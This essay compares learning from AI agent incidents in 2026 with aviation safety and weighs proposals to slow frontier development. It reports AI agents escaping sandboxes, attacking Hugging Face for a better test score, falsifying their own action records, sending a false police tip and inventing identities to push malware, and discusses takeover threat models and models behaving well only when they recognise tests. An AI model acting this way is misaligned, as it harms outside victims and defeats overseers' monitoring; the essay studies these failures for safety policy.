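Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, and in September Google confirmed a case from May. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes two more cases from Anthropic. On 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website marked as spam. Over the summer, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute,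 Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Telling the model that the people were real did little to stop it. Anthropic disclosed the Mythos 5 case on 23 October.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July (3–4 months) | 2 |
| Google's case | May | By September | September (about 4 months) | Not counted |
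| OpenAI's wallet payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October (16 weeks) | 3 |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July (10 days) | 0 |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | By 9 October | 9 October (12 weeks) | 2 |
| OpenAI's September escape | 20 September | Within minutes | 25 September (5 days) | 1 |

The last column counts releases by the same developer from the table in the previous section. That table is incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher, and it doesn't cover Google.

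The attack on Hugging Face became public before OpenAI's next main release partly because it had a victim who noticed. The wallet payment, which involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, is closer to the usual pattern. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol by the time the public heard of the payment. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, possibly before OpenAI knew about it.

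Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents there were. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public by mid-November. Not all of the more than 80 incidents were successful attacks, and one incident can affect several organisations, so the number of incidents is hard to compare with the number of organisations notified. The complaint also mentions Australian government websites. One Australian case in June involved the Medicare portal.

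Known incidents cluster in May and June, but this does not prove that agents behaved better afterwards. If an incident takes three months to find, one from September would not be found until December. But OpenAI now says it monitors all its reinforcement learning and test runs, so it should find recent incidents sooner than it found the early ones.

### Quick repairs and repeated behaviour

OpenAI's supporters can argue that the company learned quickly. It traced the attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began. It restarted its largest training run under new controls after 48 days, slightly less time than Waymo took to fix its school-bus fault. By September it could detect an escape in minutes. Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these incidents, whereas aviation often had to learn from fatal crashes.

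The leak in September was a new configuration error, and OpenAI closed it quickly, as it had closed earlier leaks. But an agent had again gone outside its sandbox while working on a task. OpenAI had completed the cycle if each leak counts as a separate failure, but not if the failure is the agents' tendency to go through any leak they find. It had not fixed that tendency ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

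The agents' tendency to find ways out matters more for judging the danger than any single leak. OpenAI spent part of the summer hardening its systems, but its agents found new ways out in September, so developers cannot count on closing every leak before an agent finds it.

The limited harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The agents did little damage partly because they were pursuing a better test score, not because OpenAI's controls stopped them. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

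### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood provided the only detailed outside check on the July attack. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. With this material, they could independently establish how the agents had organised the attack and what reasons they gave for joining it.

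The researchers could not read all the evidence themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The attackers had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, a problem that crash investigators don't face with flight recorders. They succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

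The agreed scope left out the training incidents in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not confirm what the company said about any of these. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it noted any important removals in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It admits that, in choosing some of its wording, it considered the risk that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in. The NTSB, which spent a year on the Washington collision, can investigate without a company's invitation.

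OpenAI's explanation that training had reinforced the cheating has therefore not been independently verified. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents to test it. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data and see whether its behaviour changed.

Outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs either. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems from a separate pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. On 30 September California ordered OpenAI to provide information. The state says OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about events that were already public, and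 none of the requested documents.

In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that would give four outside organisations, including METR, much more access. Inc. Russia reports that they will be able to study experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons. One of the four, Apollo Research, may examine only the models and training periods it has agreed with the company in advance.

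## Whether AI failures will come early and small enough to learn from

As far as anyone knows, the agent incidents of 2026 injured nobody, and OpenAI was able to investigate its own incidents afterwards and change its systems. If AI always fails like that, developers may learn as the airlines did, perhaps faster. Some researchers think the most important failure will be different, because an AI able to overpower people would leave nobody to investigate. Others expect many smaller failures first, either because developers release more capable models step by step or because cautious organisations are slow to hand important work to AI.

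### How the Wright brothers kept their crashes small

Aviation's first years are a good case for trial and error. Jason Crawford's *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, published by The Roots of Progress, describes how Wilbur and Orville Wright took up flying after Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, lost control in the air and broke his neck. They decided that control was the main problem and worked on it for years with gliders before they added a motor. Sometimes they flew the glider like a kite from the ground, and when they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand. The published aerodynamic tables were unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. Samuel Langley had more money and a head start, but he put power before control, and his last aircraft crashed into the water.

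The Wright brothers deliberately kept their failures small. They learned much of what they needed from kites, gliders and the wind tunnel, where mistakes had minor consequences. Even so, Orville later crashed during a demonstration and killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in an aeroplane.

Crawford doesn't claim that the pattern carries over to AI. He points out that the dangers of flight were obvious, whereas early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and many eventually needed their hands amputated. The harm from long conversations with GPT-4o was closer to the X-ray case, since it went on for months before many people recognised it.

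Two other differences between aviation and AI matter more. The crash that killed Selfridge left other people alive to work out what had gone wrong, and a severe enough AI failure might not. The Wrights could also trust what they learned from gliding over sand, because a glider flies the same way over rock. An AI model may be able to distinguish a safe test from real use, and so might behave differently in each.

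### The first-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot learn to control superintelligent AI by trial and error. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The book's online supplement includes *A Closer Look at Before and After*, which gives the reasoning in more detail:

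1. Early AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing them, so developers can test them, find faults and try again.
2. A later system, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it tried.
3. Developers have to make AI safe before that point, and it has to stay safe afterwards.
4. They can't safely test it in the later conditions, because a system with a real chance of taking over is already too dangerous to get wrong.
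5. Methods that worked on weaker systems may therefore fail the first time it matters, and nobody would get a second attempt.

Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator. You could put him in charge of a town first, but he would have a good reason to behave because the townspeople could still throw him out. Testing an AI that can't yet seize power has the same problem. Developers could trick a weak model into thinking it has a chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model dumb enough to fall for the trick differs from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it in detail. Developers might also study a model's internal workings to predict what it would do with real power. But they would need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and they couldn't test that theory in advance either.

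The argument holds only if AI becomes able to overpower humanity, training leaves it with goals that favour doing so, and it behaves well until it can win, or at least gives too few signs for anyone to correct it. Its ability doesn't have to jump suddenly, because even with smooth growth there will be a first system that could win. But a jump would make matters worse by leaving developers no time to study systems just below the dangerous level.

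Some conditions are too dangerous to test, but an untested step isn't always a dangerous one. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Nobody could prove that the A320's software was safe before airlines flew it, and it turned out well. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason beyond the lack of testing to expect failure, and theirs is that nobody understands AI well enough.

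Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, when they have reliable theories. Aviation investigators have that kind of understanding. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect* quotes a report that traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack in a single fan blade, which had broken after 32,636 cycles. Fifteen other cracked blades had averaged about 33,000, so investigators had a good idea of when such cracks appear. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares complain in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that even if people could travel back from an AI catastrophe to the week before it, experts still wouldn't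 know what the AI had been thinking.

Judging by 2026, this is a little harsh on the developers. OpenAI did diagnose the July attack, tracing it partly to training that had rewarded agents for finding shortcuts. But outsiders haven't confirmed the diagnosis, and an agent escaped again in September.

The danger also returns with each new model. Another commenter on *A non-review* compared it to a repeated game that people can lose only once. To use invented numbers, if each model generation had a 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable failure and developers replaced their models twice a year, the chance of at least one such failure over ten years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third.

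### Releasing models step by step

OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion about experience with weaker systems. It used to think human-level AI would arrive in a single moment, and at first it withheld its GPT-2 model out of caution. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, instead describes a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argues that developers should release each one, learn from how people use it and apply the lessons to the next, while society gets time to adapt. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, said that deploying weaker systems would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

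OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might limit those to trusted users or controlled settings. OpenAI's *Hello World* agrees that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them robustly, and says that studying models could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

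Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a dangerous fault that nobody has found yet would not delay a release. For the 777, by contrast, the FAA required Boeing to show that the aircraft was ready.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defends gradual release at more length in the discussion of *A non-review*. He expects a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more responsibility. Bob would run a town, then a province, and only much later a country. If the models had hidden goals, some would reveal them, because a model that still makes mistakes at other tasks is unlikely to hide its goals perfectly. Barak accepts that developers could explain these failures away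 and end in disaster, but he says they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

He also points out that many copies of a model run at the same time. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of acting on a hidden goal too early, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. But copies of the same model share their training, so if one is disposed to wait, the others may well be too.

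One of the replies to Barak shows how smooth progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it thinks the chance has reached 23 percent. It looks harmless for 22 days, then it tries. If its developers could make it overestimate its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was only 18 percent. They would probably stop the attempt and learn from it. Without such a trick, they would learn little from the 22 days before the attempt.

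Another commenter worried that models might learn to hide their intentions reliably before they are able to take over. Developers could then catch and study only weaker models that hide their intentions badly, but would need methods that work on models that hide them well. The most useful models to study would be those just good enough to escape detection, which would also be the hardest to find.

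The July attack is some evidence for Barak. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario about a rapid loss of control, had said in the same discussion that he didn't expect to see an AI scheme against its own developer, take over a data centre and then get caught. OpenAI's agents didn't go that far, but they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI caught them. So some serious failures do come before an unrecoverable one. But the agents were trying to get a better test score, so the attack is weak evidence about a model that is deliberately waiting.

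The time between models is also shorter than Barak assumed. He expected the length of task that AI can complete to quadruple every year. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold a year, and each stage lasts only two-thirds as long as he expected. A few years could make a large difference. One commenter on *The Problem* guessed that three years of work with near-human AI, before it became clearly superhuman, would make a takeover about three times less likely.

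AI systems might make up for some of the lost time by doing safety research themselves. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, each system might at first only need to build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust. This would keep each step small, but a flaw could pass from one model to the next without anyone noticing.

### Would anyone act on the warnings?

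*Preparing for a warning shot* gives one reason to expect small failures. Because AI abilities are uneven, a model may overestimate itself and make a clumsy attempt at something it can't finish. Such failures help only if people respond to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the clearest disasters will come from less capable systems, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from them. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might argue that the world needed more advanced AI to defend itself. They also write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the harm may not grow in proportion to the danger.

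*Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares AI with Covid. Experts still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but even the possibility did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The paper considers several possible AI disasters and concludes that there may never be one that leads to an adequate response.

OpenAI did respond to the July attack, but it began releasing a more capable model before the September escape had tested its repairs.

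### If organisations are slow to trust AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect caution among users to limit the harm. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. A developer can improve its models quickly, but companies still have to build products from them, and people have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Generative AI seems to have spread much faster, and 40 percent of American adults were using it in August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

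Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. An AI system would therefore have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before a similar machine controlled anything important.

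Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect lies, and safeguards outside the model can limit the damage if it deceives them. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that further research might show the risk is zero, not that anyone has shown it to be small. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

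Driverless cars fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They think safety partly explains why Waymo did better.

AI agents are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that regulators might act too late if people adopted AI very quickly, but in 2025 they had not seen this happen in consequential work. Since then, agents have spread quickly inside AI companies, and OpenAI's researchers now give them tasks that would take a person several hours. Helping to build the next model is consequential work, and an AI company can start using a new agent before it becomes a product or any outside customer adopts it. Fast adoption at AI companies doesn't show that hospitals or power companies have become less careful.

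The July attack is a bigger problem for their argument than the spread of agents. They expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so cautious customers never had the chance to turn it down. They also imagined the robot being shut down as soon as it misbehaved, but staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue.

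In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to deal with deliberate misuse. They never relied on slow adoption for this, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Tools that find security flaws on a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

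Finding flaws faster also doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them, and the delay with Brotli shows how long that can take.

### Models that recognise tests

Everyone in this dispute has to judge how a more capable model will behave in use from tests of that model or a weaker one. Tests can mislead even without deception. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly predicted sepsis from its treatment.

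A model that recognises a test may behave well only while someone is checking. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the company's o3 model to consider rules against deception before acting. The researchers then gave it opportunities to act covertly, for example by withholding information it should have shared. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and that part would disappear in ordinary use.

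Barak, one of the study's authors, cites it in the *Non-review* discussion as evidence that developers can observe and track these tendencies. Another author disagrees about what comes next. As models get better at recognising their situation and developers train them further on safety, he expects the observed misbehaviour to fall to zero "and it will seem like progress".

A model that recognises tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. By the 3/*n* calculation, 3,000 independent tests without misbehaviour would put the rate below one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. If the model recognised 99 percent of the tests and always behaved well in those, only 30 would measure its behaviour when it thinks nobody is checking, and the bound would rise to one in ten. Developers can't simply discard the tests it recognised, because a model may not mention that it has recognised one.

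Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew a program would score them, so awareness of a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In September, OpenAI's testing caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Tests still find serious problems, but we can't tell from these cases how many they miss.

In the same discussion, Barak asked what evidence from current models would change his critics' minds. One wanted failure rates near zero on safety tests within the models' abilities, and no models lying in their written reasoning or deleting codebases. Another warned against trying to drive the rates to zero, because any reduction would then look like progress.

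Monitoring ordinary use could help developers interpret a low rate of misbehaviour in tests. If a model misbehaved much more often with real users than in similar tests, it would probably be recognising the tests. But developers can make that comparison only for failures they can tolerate, which excludes an attempted takeover.

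## Proposals in 2026 to slow development or learn faster

Waymo took 53 days to fix its school-bus fault. An AI developer that fixed faults at that speed, one after another, would fix about 2.3 in the four months it takes for the best models' time horizon to double. It could raise that figure to about 4.6 by slowing the growth in abilities so that the doubling took eight months, or by learning faster so that each fix took half as long. In 2026 people inside the AI industry proposed both approaches.

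### The employees' letter

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Dario Amodei, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

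The letter asks only for the means to slow down if necessary, although CNN's report, Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described it as a call for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign it, but said in an interview that week that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. According to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), he wanted to avoid any appearance of collusion between rivals, or of companies shaping the rules to suit themselves.

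### An extra year or two

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must actually slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

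1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including on how to check that everyone complies.

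He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can, so developers could learn a lot from them in "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. He makes a good point about relevant experience, but the need for it also limits what developers could learn in that time, because some failures of later models may be as hard to study today as the July attack would have been in 2023.

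The table shows how much developers would hold back growth in the time horizon in that time, and how many repairs they could complete one after another.

| | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if the horizon doubles every 89 days | 17-fold | About 300-fold |
| Growth if it doubles every four months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Growth if it doubles every seven months | 3-fold | 11-fold |
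| Repairs as fast as Waymo's school-bus update | 7 | 14 |
| Repairs as slow as the 737 MAX's | Half of one | 1 |

A year is therefore plenty of time to fix a leaky sandbox, but it may not be enough to remove a behavior that training has reinforced, because nobody knows how long that would take.

Gaining a year would require a sharp slowdown. Suppose the dangerous swarm was 6 to 12 months away in September, and that the relevant abilities double every four months, as the time horizon does. That would put the swarm 1.5 to 3 doublings away. To delay it by a year, developers would have to stretch each doubling from four months to between 8 and 12. Returning to the old seven-month trend would gain only 4.5 to 9 months.

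### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is only about a third of a doubling time, and Anthropic would need nearly nine such delays to gain a year.

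The company is also trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

If each doubling depended on one new model, and capability research stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen a four-month doubling time by about a ninth, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to seven months. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

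The wait might still give people time to discover faults. Fourteen days would have been enough for OpenAI to trace the July attack to its own agents, but it took more than two months to discover the wallet payment.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff may help more than either delay. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. This could shorten the learning cycle as well as slow development of the next model.

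### Rivals and the cost of waiting

The main objection to slowing down is that China might not do the same. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post that mocks his plan. If American companies alone slowed down by a year, they could lose their whole lead.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, guarding against theft and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is safer than Amodei suggests, because catching up with American models is easier than pushing far beyond them.

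But restricting China's chips makes it harder to win China's cooperation. After Amodei's September essay, China warned against "fearmongering" and "vicious competition", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both countries learn from failures, but it wouldn't commit either to slowing down.

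President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. His adviser David Sacks told developers who wanted to slow down that they should do so and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow itself down, but, as the letter said, one company can't slow the frontier. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

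Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safety a false one. According to Financial Express, he advised running as fast as possible and pausing if a product isn't going to be safe. That advice works only if a company recognises the danger in time, which OpenAI failed to do before the July attack.

Delay can also do harm, which Amodei takes seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, postponing those cures by a year would mean another year of deaths that AI could have prevented. People could still use existing models in the meantime, so slowing the development of new ones wouldn't postpone every benefit by the full year. But an unrecoverable failure would eliminate the benefits. The decision therefore depends on how much an extra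 year would reduce the chance of such a failure, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Altman's comparison with air accidents

Altman argued for learning faster at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September. He said some accidents are unavoidable with new technology, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He suggested the FAA and the NTSB as models for the AI industry, which would learn as much as it could from each accident and respond. He also said developers should slow down if safety work can't stay ahead of what their models can do.

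He later clarified that he wasn't equating the attack on Hugging Face with a plane crash, which he called much worse. He meant that the industry might never have accidents on that scale if it learns quickly from small ones, Financial Express reports.

With that clarification, his comparison is reasonable. Small AI accidents can serve as precursors, as near misses did for the airlines. But passengers don't have to rely on the airlines' willingness to learn, because the NTSB can investigate without an airline's consent and the FAA can ground an aircraft. Altman said the world should trust AI companies to do the right thing, and five days later an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox.

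AI investigators may also have to work faster than the NTSB, which took a year to investigate the Washington collision, because models change so much in a year. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the July attack 37 days after OpenAI discovered its role. That is encouragingly fast, even for a narrow investigation.

### What an incident database can't do

Recording AI incidents is much easier than investigating them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, relies heavily on news reports. Its editors can record that an agent broke into a server, but they can't demand the agent's logs, question the engineers or make other developers check for the same fault.

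A list of incidents also needs a measure of exposure. In the Washington case, investigators could compare the number of close encounters with the number of flights. If recorded AI incidents double from one month to the next, agents may have become more dangerous, developers may have run twice as many of them, or monitoring may have improved.

Fear of blame is another obstacle. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that investigations under international aviation rules are meant to prevent another accident, not assign liability. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. AI developers have no comparable system. California's case against OpenAI uses what the company told investigators, which gives other developers a reason to say as little as possible.

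Amodei wants the law to require developers to publicly report serious incidents and to leave them liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Aviation shows that these aims can be compatible. Victims' families can sue an airline, but the safety investigation has a separate purpose and its own rules.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could detect and diagnose problems sooner. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes one such arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

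Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust the results.

If evaluators had been working inside OpenAI in May, they might have asked why agents were leaving notes for one another. METR will also take part in OpenAI's pilot programme, so its staff might recognise a problem at one company that they have already seen at the other, though confidentiality may prevent them from sharing the details. thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they haven't fully kept their promise of employee-like access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

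### Safety cases before training

OpenAI also wants developers to look for faults before a training run begins. On 29 September it published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage where its agents had learned to look for shortcuts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover use of the finished model, inside the company or by the public. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is much weaker than a requirement.

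By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. Its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the decisions, whereas a planemaker has to convince the FAA.

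AI models can do harm during training and tests, whereas aircraft under construction don't normally endanger the public. A safety case for training therefore has to show that the process is safe before anyone knows exactly what the finished model can do. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out, but a new model may be stronger than those models by the time its training ends.

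On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a similar requirement for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes shared limits on AI abilities, which developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what models do. Progress would then depend on evidence rather than a set date, much as the FAA allowed longer ocean flights once engines had proved reliable.

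The FAA could count engine shutdowns, which were obviously connected to the danger. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code, and even an accurate score wouldn't show how dangerous a model was.

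### Does AI already know its destination?

Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, believes AI can shorten a journey that took aviation most of the 20th century, "because we already know what the destination looks like". The destination he means is safety assurance that other countries trust and independent experts can verify. He told The Straits Times in September that agreement on global rules was achievable within this decade.

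He is probably right that institutions can develop faster the second time. Countries agreed on some of the first international flying rules in 1919 but did not create today's global aviation body until the 1940s. AI regulators can start from that example, and a confidential reporting system for AI could copy much of NASA's design. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

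But aviation's institutions also needed technical knowledge. Even with today's reporting systems and international treaties, British regulators in 1950 wouldn't have known that a strength test could make the Comet's cabin look safer than it was. Similarly, an AI inspector in 2026 may know what a good safety system looks like, but nobody has a reliable test of how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

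Zhang's timetable is also long by AI standards. It runs from December 2026 to the end of 2030, about four years, which is enough for 12 doublings of the time horizon if each takes four months. The time horizon would then grow about 4,000-fold, though the trend may not last that long. If developers slowed each doubling to between 8 and 12 months, it would grow 16-fold to 64-fold. New institutions would still have a lot to keep up with, but far less than at the present pace.

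### Promises and law

Almost all of these measures were still voluntary in early December. Anthropic can end its waiting period, and OpenAI can change its safety reviews. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, encourages steps such as outside evaluation but isn't legally enforceable.

A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for that law while keeping a separate policy, and worries that companies could satisfy future reporting rules only on paper. The closest American AI had come to a grounding was earlier in 2026, when the federal government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing national security. AFP reports that both companies complied voluntarily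 until the government reversed the orders.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants Congress to make several of the voluntary steps compulsory. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government body or licensed auditors would test the models, and the authorities could stop a model's training or use if the danger was too great. He still opposes a complete pause.

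Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the officials who would hold this power. He also thinks established companies would write rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. The 737 MAX shows that a regulator can fail, but the FAA failed there by trusting the manufacturer too much, which is a reason to make regulators more independent rather than to go without them.

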